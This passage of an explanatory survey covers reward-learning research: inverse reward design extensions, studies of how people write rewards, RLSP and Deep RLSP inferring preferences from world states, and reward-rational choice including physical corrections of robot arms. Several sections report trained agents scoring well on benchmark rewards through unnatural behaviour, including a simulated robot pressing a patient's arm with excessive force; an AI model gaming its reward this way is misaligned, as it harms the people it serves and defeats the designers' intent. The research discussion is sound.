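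They tested the method on a shopping task with 100 flights, each with 20 features, and on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 hot and cold objects to approach or avoid. Questions that compared a few randomly chosen rewards led to lower regret than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions, and carefully chosen questions did better still. A simulated designer, rather than a person, answered the questions according to the Boltzmann model, with the same β of 0.5 that the program used to interpret the answers. The results are a best case because the program's model of the designer was exactly right. In one experiment, the true reward included interactions between features, but the program assumed a simple weighted sum. It became confident about the reward and still performed badly in new environments.

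All the questions were about a single training environment. If that environment has no lava, no question about it can reveal what Alice thinks of lava. Mindermann and colleagues listed this among the method's limitations.

One developer reused their code to try to fix this. The program works through batches of 12-by-12 grids, chooses each question to suit a whole batch, and plans cautiously from what it has learned so far, so a new batch can introduce features that earlier ones lacked. The developer reported that it came close to the best possible performance after about 30 updates, compared with about 50 for the original. When new features appeared, the cautious planner's results varied about half as much as an ordinary planner's, but it scored worse on average while the program was still unsure of the reward. The developer self-published the project, and the program drew its answers from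 a known true reward, so the figures are weak evidence of how it would work with a person.

### Finding the road where the reward fails

Engineers often discover that a reward is wrong when a car meets an unusual situation on the road. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) tried to find such errors earlier. Their program treats the designer's current reward as evidence, computes the IRD posterior, and proposes a new environment to her. She writes a reward that works there, the program updates its posterior, and the process repeats.

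Suppose two candidate rewards remain. On an open road, both produce the same lane change, so no reward the designer writes for that road can distinguish them. On a road where a slow car is next to a traffic cone, one makes the car squeeze through the gap and the other makes it brake. The designer's reward for this second road will probably settle which is right, so the program proposes that road. More generally, the program scores each road by how much it expects the designer's next reward to narrow the posterior. He and Dragan looked only one proposal ahead and, to save computation, assumed when scoring roads that the designer's next reward would be exactly the true one.

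In their test, a simulated car had to merge into the leftmost lane among traffic cones and other cars driving at constant speed. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, lane position and distance from other cars. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than proposing random roads or the most crowded ones. He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their institution to design rewards over four rounds with each approach. Since nobody knew the experts' true rewards, they counted how often the car broke seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. The rewards from the information-seeking method led to the fewest violations on average.

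Some of the most useful roads looked easy. On one with only two other cars, the current reward caused a crash. On others, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. This broke none of the seven rules, but the experts still judged the behaviour bad. He and Dragan used these cases to argue against simply searching for roads where the car breaks rules, a practice they described as common in industry. Such a search finds only failures that someone has already written a rule against.

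The proposed roads have a similar limit. He and Dragan generated them by varying the positions of cars and cones in a simulator, so the program could find a dangerous arrangement of familiar objects but never a new kind of object. In Lavaland, it would be able to show Alice lava only if someone had already put lava in the simulator. He and Dragan acknowledged that the method works best when the development environments cover everything the robot will meet later.

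### How people write rewards

All of these versions keep IRD's assumption that a designer's reward works nearly as well as possible in the environments she tests. Researchers outside Berkeley have since found that designers usually work by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts from eight research teams that had trained self-driving agents. All eight had started with a weighted sum of features and adjusted it by hand until the agent drove acceptably. IRD also needs a precise description of the problem for which the designer wrote her reward, which published work often omits. Of the ten papers the study examined most closely, only one fully described its reward, its time step, the conditions that end a drive and the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

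In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They also watched 30 people with research experience or advanced training in the field design a reward function for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it became thirsty at random. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

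Of the 30 participants, 25 wrote a reward that captured the task when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues took this as support for IRD, since a reward that is right in some layouts and wrong in others is better treated as an observation about the goal than as its definition.

Their results fit IRD's model of human error less well. Five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layouts, and many of the mistakes had the same cause. Most participants (83 percent) ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, and only 30 percent mentioned that the agent adds up its reward over time. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 to being both, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under these sensible-looking numbers is to stay at the water and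 drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 at almost every step and avoids the −1 it would risk on the way to the food.

An IRD robot given this reward would work out that it produces an agent that never leaves the water, and conclude that the designer probably wanted something like that. If the robot assumed a more skilled designer (a higher β), it would be more confident in this conclusion. Under the Boltzmann model, such a serious mistake is very unlikely, but here it followed directly from a common way of thinking about rewards.

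Designers also judge a reward by how well a particular algorithm learns from it. Booth and colleagues ran 5,196 rewards for the food-and-water task through the same learning algorithm with different settings, and the resulting rankings of the rewards were only weakly related. With one reward, the agent spent about seven times as long without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was right in the easy layouts, 15 had tried another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. IRD computes the behaviour that a reward would produce in a near-optimal robot, so if the designer was watching a half-trained agent, the robot infers her wishes from behaviour she never saw.

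The Berkeley studies had these problems only mildly or not at all. Ratner's participants could see the route they were aiming for and check the result of each change, and the robots planned with a known model instead of learning by trial and error.

### A plan for every candidate

Planning also makes IRD computationally demanding, since the robot has to solve the whole task once for every alternative reward it compares. Mindermann and colleagues limited the computation by drawing most of their comparisons from a pool of 100 rewards and planning with each one in advance, so the program did no planning during the questioning.

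He and Dragan could not do that, because each question involved new environments. Their program had to plan for every candidate reward on every candidate road, which they called the "main speed limit". With 1,000 rewards and 100 roads, one question would take 100,000 plans. They solved many plans at once, which was possible because the simulated car followed known, smooth equations of motion, and they noted that this would not work for planning problems in general.

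In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns a task by trial and error, often over millions of steps, so each plan requires a training run. If a run took an hour, the 100,000 runs for that one question would take more than 11 years on a single machine. He and Dragan called the naive combination of reinforcement learning and reward inference intractable and left a better one as an open question. A possible remedy, which they also left to future work, is to train one fast planner that can handle many rewards.

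According to a comment on an online AI safety forum, at least one CHAI project attempted to scale up IRD and "it proved challenging to get working". The comment does not explain what the project tried or why it failed, so it is unclear whether the method required too much computation.

### Where reward design went instead

There is little sign that anyone has used IRD in robotics, driving or deep reinforcement learning since 2024. Other researchers mention it mostly as related work. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) includes the active version in a table of methods that learn with a person's help, and lists only the shopping task and the grid as its tests.

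Something like it is still needed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive framework for checking whether a reward is sound. The closest was a list of eight sanity checks to do by hand. One asks whether the reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, which the review considered impractical to check manually in a setting as complex as traffic. Three years earlier, He and Dragan had automated part of the search for such behaviour, though only for one simplified merging task.

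Some recent work checks a written reward without inferring what the designer meant by it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure of how closely the preferences implied by a reward match the preferences a person states when comparing sets of trajectories. The measure requires no assumptions about how people write rewards, but it relies on the person's stated preferences being accurate. It also provides no fallback for a robot that meets something the comparisons didn't cover.

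The more popular approach is to have a language model write the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and the Anthropic Fellows Program, compares methods that do this, and uses "IRD" to mean "iterative reward design". A language model writes several rewards as code, a learning algorithm trains an agent on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. The paper's benchmark implements 14 published methods, but the paper does not cite the 2017 paper on inverse reward design.

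These methods also need at least one training run per candidate reward, but they need far fewer candidates. One of them, Eureka, trains eight agents per round, for a million steps each in an example from the benchmark. The benchmark's own method used 40 training runs for a full search. Estimating IRD's normalising constant from 1,000 sampled rewards would take as much training as 25 such searches, for a single environment. A search also only has to find one reward that works well, not determine how probable every alternative is.

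Most of the searches treat a benchmark's score as the goal, a weakness that IRD was meant to address. Two members of the research team watched the trained agents and rated how well they completed each task and how natural their behaviour looked. On a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75 percent of the score for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote a controller that hopped while facing backwards, and it scored about as well. In another simulation, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch did well on the task's standard reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

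## What can a robot learn from the state in which it finds the world?

A robot that uses inverse reward design (IRD) learns nothing about things missing from its designer's tests. Shah and colleagues looked for more evidence in the place where the robot works. An unbroken vase there, for example, suggests that people have been walking around it.

People make this kind of inference without thinking about it. Somebody who finds an elaborate house of cards in a room will move carefully, even if they have never seen one before. Lindner and Shah (2021) explained in *Learning what to do by simulating the past* that the visitor knows the cards didn't stack themselves, and that nobody would put in so much effort without caring about the result. On TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Shah imagined a machine that knows physics but nothing about people. On Earth it would find liquids standing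 in glasses that are easy to tip over, and could infer that somebody wants the liquids to stay there.

A robot can infer people's preferences from states of the world that take effort to maintain. Keeping a vase whole in a room that people cross every day takes care, so Alice would do it under few of the rewards she might have. Dust settles on the vase whatever she wants, so it is not evidence of her wishes. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) draws this distinction and uses the same idea to explain why doing nothing is often a safe choice for a robot. If people have already arranged a room to their liking, most changes make it worse.

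### From one state to a reward

Shah and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), by changing what the robot observes in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The robot sees only the state in which the person left the world, not her actions, so it has to consider every past that could have led to that state.

The calculation starts with the probability of one complete past. Let ξ be a trajectory in which Alice starts in state s₁, takes action a₁, arrives in s₂, and so on. If w stands for the weights in her reward, then

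P(ξ | w) = P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁, w) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂, w) · P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

P(s₁) is the probability that Alice started in s₁. The factors with π are the probabilities of her choices, and the remaining factors are the transition probabilities of the MDP. Alice is Boltzmann-rational at every step, and the value of an action includes the future reward she can expect from it.

The robot sees only the last state, s, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there:

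P(s | w) = Σ P(ξ | w), over every ξ that ends in s

RLSP looks for the weights that make this sum as large as possible. It starts from a guess, works out which small change to the weights would raise the logarithm of the sum fastest, makes the change and repeats. The slope of the logarithm of a sum is the sum of the slopes divided by the sum itself, and from this it follows that

∇ ln P(s | w) = Σ P(ξ | s, w) · ∇ ln P(ξ | w)

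where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to each weight, and P(ξ | s, w) is the probability of a past given the observed state and the current guess. Every past pulls the weights in the direction that would make it more likely, and the more probable pasts pull harder. If actions have certain outcomes, the pull of one past is the feature totals along it minus the totals Alice could be expected to collect from the same start if the current guess were right. If chance plays a part, a further term corrects for luck, because Alice did not know the outcome when she acted.

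Suppose three equally long routes lead to Alice's door, one through the vase, one round it over a carpet and one round it over bare floor, and she has made one trip. With all weights at zero, each route has a probability of one third. The vase is intact, so she took one of the two detours, each with a probability of one half. A detour breaks no vases, while a random trip breaks a third of a vase on average, so the weight on broken vases falls from 0 to −1/3. The detours cross the carpet half the time and a random trip only a third of the time, so the weight on carpets rises from 0 to 1/6. The new weights raise the probability of an intact vase from 67 to 75 percent. The weight on carpets rises only because one of the detours happens to cross the carpet. More trips strengthen the evidence about the vase. If Alice were indifferent to everything, the vase would survive ten trips less than 2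 percent of the time.

Listing every possible past is impractical, since five possible actions over twenty steps give about 95 trillion sequences. In a small grid world, the robot can instead compute the exact answer by keeping a running total for each state and carrying these totals forward one step at a time.

RLSP returns a single best set of weights, so it lacks the uncertainty that keeps an IRD robot out of the lava. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the whole posterior, but dropped it after early trials because it was slower and noisier. They noted that a full posterior would let a robot plan cautiously or ask Alice about features it was unsure of.

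### Five small rooms

The inferred reward usually scores the observed state higher than any other, so a robot that pursued it alone would tend to stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore also gave the robot a specified reward that left something out, and had it plan with a weighted sum of the two:

w_final = w_Alice + λ · w_specified

The number λ (lambda) sets the balance between the specified reward and the reward inferred from the starting state. "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compared RLSP with a robot that followed the specified reward alone and with two robots that were also penalized for side effects. One penalty grew with any change in the features from the robot's first state, and the other, relative reachability, counted only changes that made other states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing. In these tests, the RLSP robot knew where Alice, the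 human, had started.

| Room | Specified reward alone | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
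| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the vase room, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight and carpets a small positive one, for the same reason as in the example above. The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that was penalized for changed features broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, since no preference about it would help explain what the robot saw.

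The apple room tested whether a robot could infer a task it had not been given. The specified reward was zero everywhere, and two apples lay in a basket that had been empty at the start. The RLSP robot kept harvesting. The robots with penalties did not, because neither penalty gives a robot any reason to pick an apple.

In the battery room, the train stops after ten steps without a fresh battery, and Alice has already used one of her two. In the easy version, the robot is told to keep the train running. In the hard version, it is told only about the door. Both penalties treat using up a battery as damage, so the robots using them let the train stop in the hard version. The RLSP robot delivered the battery in both versions, though partly for the wrong reason. It concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries, because a missing battery fits either explanation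 almost equally well. A robot that acted on the second conclusion in another setting might throw her batteries away.

RLSP failed when the vase stood far from Alice's shortest route but on the robot's. Alice was unlikely to break the vase whether or not she cared about it, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared, and the robot walked through it. In this case RLSP assigns a weight near zero to breaking the vase, which looks the same as a finding that Alice doesn't mind if it breaks.

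Shah and colleagues designed these rooms to show the properties of their method, and they gave the robot the rules of each world and hand-coded features. The table therefore shows what RLSP can do in principle, not how often it would succeed in a real house.

### Combining it with what Alice asked for

Adding the two rewards is a rough solution. Alice gives a robot instructions because she wants something to change, but the inferred reward favours leaving everything as it is, a tendency Shah called a "status quo bias" in his dissertation. If her room is messy, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to tidy it, even when she has asked it to.

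Shah and colleagues also tried using the specified reward as a prior, so that RLSP started from Alice's instructions and adjusted them to fit the state. This looks more principled than adding the two rewards, but it assumes that her overall wishes probably resemble her instructions, even though an instruction to change something predictably differs from the wishes that shaped the room. The two approaches performed about equally well, with some evidence that adding the rewards was more robust.

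Shah and colleagues suggested splitting the inferred reward into Alice's errand, such as going to the black door, and the conditions she wants to preserve, such as unbroken vases. The robot would then add only the conditions to its instructions. Otherwise it might take up her errand instead of the one she gave it, for example by picking apples on its way to the door. Several people using the same house have different errands but mostly the same conditions, which might let an algorithm separate them. They left that to future work, along with having the robot ask Alice when the two rewards conflict.

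### When the robot does not know how it all began

A robot usually won't know what state a house was in when Alice began to act on it. Shah and colleagues reran their experiments in the same rooms, treating every possible starting state as equally likely. The penalty on broken vases shrank, because from many starting points Alice would never have come near the vase. The small bonus for carpets almost disappeared, and the weight on apples fell because the basket might already have held one or two. The robot still behaved well in all these rooms.

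The robot also stopped breaking the far-away vase. Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there to the black door ran through the vase, so the intact vase was evidence of her preferences again. The robot did better knowing less about the past because it considered a wider range of pasts.

The robot also needs to know how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, almost any reward fits the state, so it falls back on the specified reward. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, but it misjudges how much she wanted tasks done. For example, if it assumes she took 100 steps to pick two apples, it infers that she didn't want apples much.

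### Simulating the past in reverse

An algorithm can't keep a running total for every state of a walking robot, because the robot's joints can take a continuous range of positions. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Lindner and Shah's post of the same name, introduces an algorithm called Deep RLSP. It samples 200 likely pasts instead of adding up all of them.

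It generates each one backwards from the observed state, using two neural networks. The inverse policy predicts the action Alice has just taken, and the inverse dynamics model predicts the state in which she took it. The program repeats these predictions to go further back. To train the inverse dynamics model, Lindner and colleagues recorded a simulated robot moving mostly at random. From these recordings, the network learns to predict the previous state from an action and the state that followed. The inverse policy has to match the way Alice would act, so the program trains an ordinary policy on its current estimate of her reward, then trains the inverse policy on the resulting behaviour.

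A third network learns the features by encoding each state as 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the state. The reward is still a weighted sum of these numbers. Lindner and colleagues did not have a network learn the reward directly, because a single state contains too little information. A reward of one for the observed state and zero for every other state would explain the observation perfectly but be useless.

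To improve its guess at the weights, the program

1. simulates backwards from the observed state for T steps and averages the features it finds,
2. simulates forwards for T steps from the states it has reached, using the policy for the current guess, and averages those features,
3. raises the weights on features that are commoner in the backward runs and lowers the weights on those that are commoner in the forward runs.

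If the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, she breaks it in the forward runs. The backward runs start from an intact vase, so the vase is intact throughout them, and the comparison lowers the reward for breaking it. The weights stop changing when the two sets of runs match.

The horizon T starts at one step and grows to ten. Lindner and colleagues found this gradual lengthening crucial, because short runs are much easier to match than long ones. Horizons of up to 30 steps gave worse results because errors build up with each backward step. Their training method also ignores what the designers know about where Alice began. If the observed state shows her leaving San Francisco airport, knowing whether she came from New York or Tokyo would help infer which flight she took, but the inverse models cannot use that information.

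### Results in a physics simulator

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on three standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The program has to balance a pole in Inverted Pendulum, control a two-legged runner in Half-Cheetah and control a one-legged robot in Hopper. For each task, they trained a policy on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs and gave only those states to Deep RLSP. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored it on the true reward.

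They compared it with GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL had more information, since it received the action and the next state along with each observed state. They also tried a shortcut that ignores the past and rewards the robot for resembling the average observed state. Each table cell gives the average scores over three runs for 1, 10 and 50 states.

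| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance only | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, forward | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
| Half-Cheetah, backward | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | −335 / −283 / 2,113 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
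| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

Deep RLSP got the cheetah running at about half the full score, while GAIL mostly failed to move it in the right direction. GAIL balanced the pole perfectly, while Deep RLSP's standard errors on that task are about as large as its averages, as they would be if one run succeeded and two failed. The Hopper scores depend on how the task treats a fall. The Deep RLSP robots hopped and then fell over, while the GAIL robots stood still or toppled slowly and so lasted longer.

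The shortcut did about as well as Deep RLSP on the forward cheetah and far better on the backward one. A MuJoCo state includes the speed of each joint, so one snapshot of a running cheetah already shows that it is running. The scores give little reason to simulate the past for these tasks.

Simulating the past mattered more for skills that are harder to infer from a single state. Lindner and colleagues used a program that invents skills on its own to produce a cheetah that balanced on its front leg and another that moved in big leaps. From one state of the balancing cheetah, Deep RLSP learned to balance on one leg and edge forward, although the cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell on its back. From one state of the leaping cheetah, it learned to hop erratically, and it needed 50 states to match the original fairly closely. The shortcut produced nothing like either skill. GAIL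 learned to balance on the front leg and head from one example, but lost the skill when given more. Lindner and colleagues judged these results by watching videos because the measure they had tried was inconclusive.

They took these skills directly from the policies that Deep RLSP trains briefly as it runs. When they optimised the inferred rewards at length, the jumping cheetah became very erratic and the balancing one tended to fall over or do forward flips. The rewards were good enough to guide a weak optimiser but failed under a stronger one, much as badly written rewards do.

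Trained programs, not people, produced all of these states, which were captured in mid-movement. The program standing in for the person had the same body as the robot, so the robot could copy the behaviour it inferred. Lindner and colleagues tested the original purpose, sparing things that people care about, only in the old grid rooms with the hand-made features, where Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had. To balance the two rewards there, they increased the weight on the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. This worked because they already knew that the specified reward was wrong, which the designer of a household robot would not know.

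### What can mislead the inference

Shah listed several reasons why RLSP couldn't be trusted in the real world. One is that the robot has to know how the world works. A robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones, but doesn't know that dust settles by itself, will conclude that Alice works to keep her vase dusty. A robot with no such knowledge could still try to preserve whatever it often sees, such as intact vases, but it would then also stop people from putting warning signs near cliffs, since most cliffs have none. Shah worried more about features. How the world works is a matter of fact, which a capable system should be able to learn, but he was unsure whether the right features are also facts or already express human values.

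RLSP also assumes that Alice finished acting at the moment the robot arrived. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she wants packing boxes in the living room. Shah and his co-authors took this assumption from the IRL method they had adapted, where it does less harm, and noticed the problem when the work was nearly done. On TalkRL, Shah mentioned the alternative of treating the observed state as a moment picked from an endless run of behaviour.

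RLSP assumes a single person with fixed preferences, but real environments are shaped by many people, who interfere with one another and whose preferences change. Lindner and colleagues expected that learning from several people would need new algorithms, because each person's choices are limited by what others do. A state can also fall short of what a person wants. In their example, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so a robot could hardly learn from it how clean he would like it to be.

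People also care about things they did not arrange. They need oxygen in the air but did not put it there, so RLSP would not learn that they want it, and might even infer from the state of the atmosphere that they want more carbon dioxide. Shah and colleagues thought this hardly mattered for a household robot but could matter for more capable systems.

For these reasons, Shah wrote that nobody should use the inferred reward as a utility function, a complete statement of what to maximise. Without a good model of Alice's mistakes, a robot that learns from what she has done cannot do better than she did, so it should mostly leave things as they are. He hoped the method would supply common-sense rules about what not to do. He guessed that watching many people for a long time would give better rewards than RLSP, which is more fragile when its model is slightly wrong, but he expected both to give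 bad rewards.

### Compared with a penalty on change

A penalty on change doesn't depend on what people have done, so it avoids many of these problems. It protects the far-away vase and would penalize a robot for using up the oxygen. But it also discourages welcome changes. Shah and Krasheninnikov gave the example of a robot asked for coffee, which might go out and buy a cup to keep its impact low, because making one would affect the water and the coffee maker.

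Shah doubted that any penalty size would solve this. A small penalty may not prevent a disaster, and a large one may keep the robot from doing anything useful. He thought a medium one could have both problems. He did not propose RLSP as a replacement because it was never meant to prevent catastrophes.

The comparison in the table above favours RLSP, because Shah and colleagues designed the rooms. Researchers had tested relative reachability in rooms with no sign that anyone had been living there, so Shah expected RLSP to fail in them and did not run it. He considered this a flaw in the rooms, since people have shaped most of the places where a household robot will work. A designer could combine the two methods, using the inferred weights where Alice's past gives evidence of her wishes and a penalty where it doesn't. The penalty would help with the far-away vase, for example.

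### Joining it to inverse reward design

RLSP fits more naturally with IRD. Shah suggested using IRD while designers test the robot, then using the resulting posterior as the prior for RLSP once the robot is in the real world. The two methods draw on different sources of evidence, so each can fill gaps the other leaves.

Suppose the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely for the lava that Alice never tested. It arrives at its new workplace and sees a worn footpath that bends round the lava. If such a path would appear with a probability of 0.9 when lava is worth −10, 0.5 when it is worth nothing and 0.1 when it is worth +10, the probabilities of the three weights become 60, 33 and 7 percent, and their average is −5.3. Even a robot that simply maximises expected reward will now take the detour. Shah thought it plausible that combining IRD with evidence from the state of the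 world could make worst-case planning unnecessary, but said this was hard to test because the worlds researchers had built for IRD had no people living in them.

### Later work

Shah's dissertation gave the inferred reward a more modest role, as the belief a robot starts with in an assistance game and revises as it interacts with the person. He had joined DeepMind by January 2021, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021). Jeon and colleagues listed the state of the world as one of many kinds of human feedback. Lindner and Shah expected their simple way of training the networks to fail in much bigger environments and on real robots, but they hoped that improvements in learned models of the world would solve this.

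Household-robot researchers also look to behaviour for preferences that people leave unstated. The benchmark in *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) gives a simulated robot recordings of three past episodes and an incomplete instruction in a new scene, then tests whether it can work out which of 290 preferences applies. Some of these concern how full to fill a container or where to put perishable food, and a robot could partly infer them from a well-kept kitchen. Others concern the order of the work, such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it, and a finished kitchen often shows no trace of that order.

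## Can every kind of human feedback be read as a choice?

Inverse reward design (IRD) treats a written reward as a choice among the rewards the designer could have written. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) similarly treats a demonstration as a choice among the routes the person could have taken. Jeon and colleagues proposed that a robot can interpret most human signals this way, including a push, a spoken instruction or a press of the off switch. They called a signal that fits this pattern a reward-rational choice. Their paper is partly a survey, since other researchers had already found ways to learn from most of these signals. The new claim was that one formula covers them.

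### Options, groundings and a noisy choice

To use the formula, a robot needs a set of options, meaning everything the person could have done instead. It also needs a grounding function, which maps each option to the robot trajectories it stands for. A reward function scores trajectories, so without a grounding the robot has no way to score a sentence or a finger on a button. If C is the set of options and ψ is the grounding function, a person with reward r picks option c with probability

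P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. When an option stands for several trajectories, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about r.

As β grows without limit, the signal becomes a constraint on the reward:

r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in C

The robot can then discard every candidate reward that breaks the constraint. This is easier to compute than a full posterior, but it makes mistakes permanent. If Alice presses the off switch by accident, the robot rules out her real reward. With a finite β, that reward would only become less likely, and later evidence could make it more likely again.

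Jeon and colleagues' argument for the Boltzmann form, that people settle for good enough, draws on the economist Herbert Simon. To get from there to the formula, they maximised the entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), while holding the average reward at a fixed shortfall from the best available. The solution satisfies

ln p(c) = β · r(ψ(c)) + constant

for every option. Taking exponentials and rescaling gives the formula above. Here β is the number that makes the average come out right.

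Suppose two options differ by one unit of reward. A person whose choices fall short of the better option by 0.27 on average has β = 1, and one whose choices fall short by 0.05 has a β of about 3. If the average shortfall is 0.5, the person is choosing at random and β is zero. Above 0.5, β is negative and the person tends to pick the worse option.

The derivation applies to one set of options at a time. If the same person falls short by 0.27 on average when the options are ten units apart, her β is 0.36, and she picks the worse option about once in 37 choices. A robot that still assumed β = 1 would predict that mistake about once in 22,000 choices. Settling for good enough therefore supports the formula's form, but not the common practice of using a single β for choices with very different stakes.

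### Eight kinds of feedback

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent by the push |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | Pressing: the trajectory so far, then standing still. Doing nothing: the planned trajectory |
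| Language | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | All trajectories that fit the instruction, with equal weight |
| Proxy reward | Every reward the designer could have written | The robot's behaviour under that reward in the training environment |
| Praise and punishment | Praise or punishment | Praise: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person expected |
| State of the world | Every state in which she could have left the world | All her possible pasts that end in that state, with equal weight |

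The person sees all the options only when making a comparison. For a demonstration, the designers have to guess what the options were, but the robot still benefits because the person searched among far more options than anyone could list.

The options a person chooses from also determine what a robot can learn from the choice. Jeon and colleagues illustrated this with a grid containing a rug and a goal, where the robot had to learn how much a person cared about staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. A comparison between two trajectories that both reached the goal ruled out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but revealed nothing about the goal. A demonstration ruled out those rewards and also ones under which the goal is bad, because the person could have gone somewhere else. A physical correction was nearly as informative as a demonstration, but revealed nothing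 about the goal because every possible corrected path still ended there.

### Pushing a robot arm

Robot arms that work near people usually give way to a push. Under impedance control, the most common method, an arm behaves as if a spring connected it to its planned path, so it returns to that path as soon as the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that people often push a robot because its plan is wrong. If an arm is carrying Alice's mug too high and she pushes it down, the arm should keep the mug low for the rest of the trip.

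Their program first estimates the path Alice wants. Moving only the point she pushed would put a spike in the path, so the program also moves the neighbouring points, by less and less towards the start and the goal, which stay where they are. It then compares this bent path, ξ_H, with the robot's plan, ξ_R, and changes the weights:

w ← w + α · (φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R))

Here φ stands for the feature totals along a path and α sets the size of the step. Suppose Alice's push lowers the total for height from 0.8 to 0.5. With α = 2, the weight on height falls from 0 to −0.6. The arm then plans and follows a new path using the new weights. Because the weight on height has changed, the arm also stays low when it passes a second table, which it would not do if the push had only bent its current path.

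Bajcsy and colleagues derived this rule from a Boltzmann model in which Alice prefers paths with a high reward but avoids large changes because they take effort. Exact inference would be too slow for an arm that has to react while somebody is holding it, so they approximated the sum over all possible paths and kept only the most probable set of weights. This discards the uncertainty that an IRD robot uses to stay out of lava. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) compared the fast method with a fuller one in a simulation simple enough to run both. The fast method's regret was 0.62 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.55 for the fuller one.

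Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule on ten people at Berkeley, who corrected a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, held it too high in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. In all three, people pushed less and for less time when the arm learned than when it used impedance control, and the arm's path came closer to the intended one. On a seven-point scale for whether the robot understood what they wanted, they gave the learning arm an average of 5.1 and the arm under impedance control 1.7. They did not find the learning arm more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

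The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had shown them the path to produce. The arm also had only two features to consider, its speed and the one that was wrong in that task. With more features, the arm can learn the wrong thing from a push. If Alice's downward push also tilts the mug, so that the total for tilt rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the rule raises the weight on tilt by 0.2, and the arm starts to favour tilted mugs.

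Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that a push changed most, which in this example is height. In a simulation where the person tended to accidentally pull the arm towards herself, this meant she had to correct it in an average of 3.56 time steps instead of 5.24.

The results with 12 people were more mixed. When the arm started with the wrong weights for both height and tilt, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights closer to the right ones. When only height was wrong, this method protected the correct weight on tilt but learned height less accurately. In both tasks the arm changed its weights in the wrong direction less often with one-at-a-time updates, but the force people used, the time they spent and the regret of the arm's path did not differ significantly. The two rules make different assumptions about Alice's options. Updating everything assumes that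 she could have given any push and meant every part of the one she gave, while updating one feature assumes that she meant to change one thing and that the rest was a slip.

### Instructions

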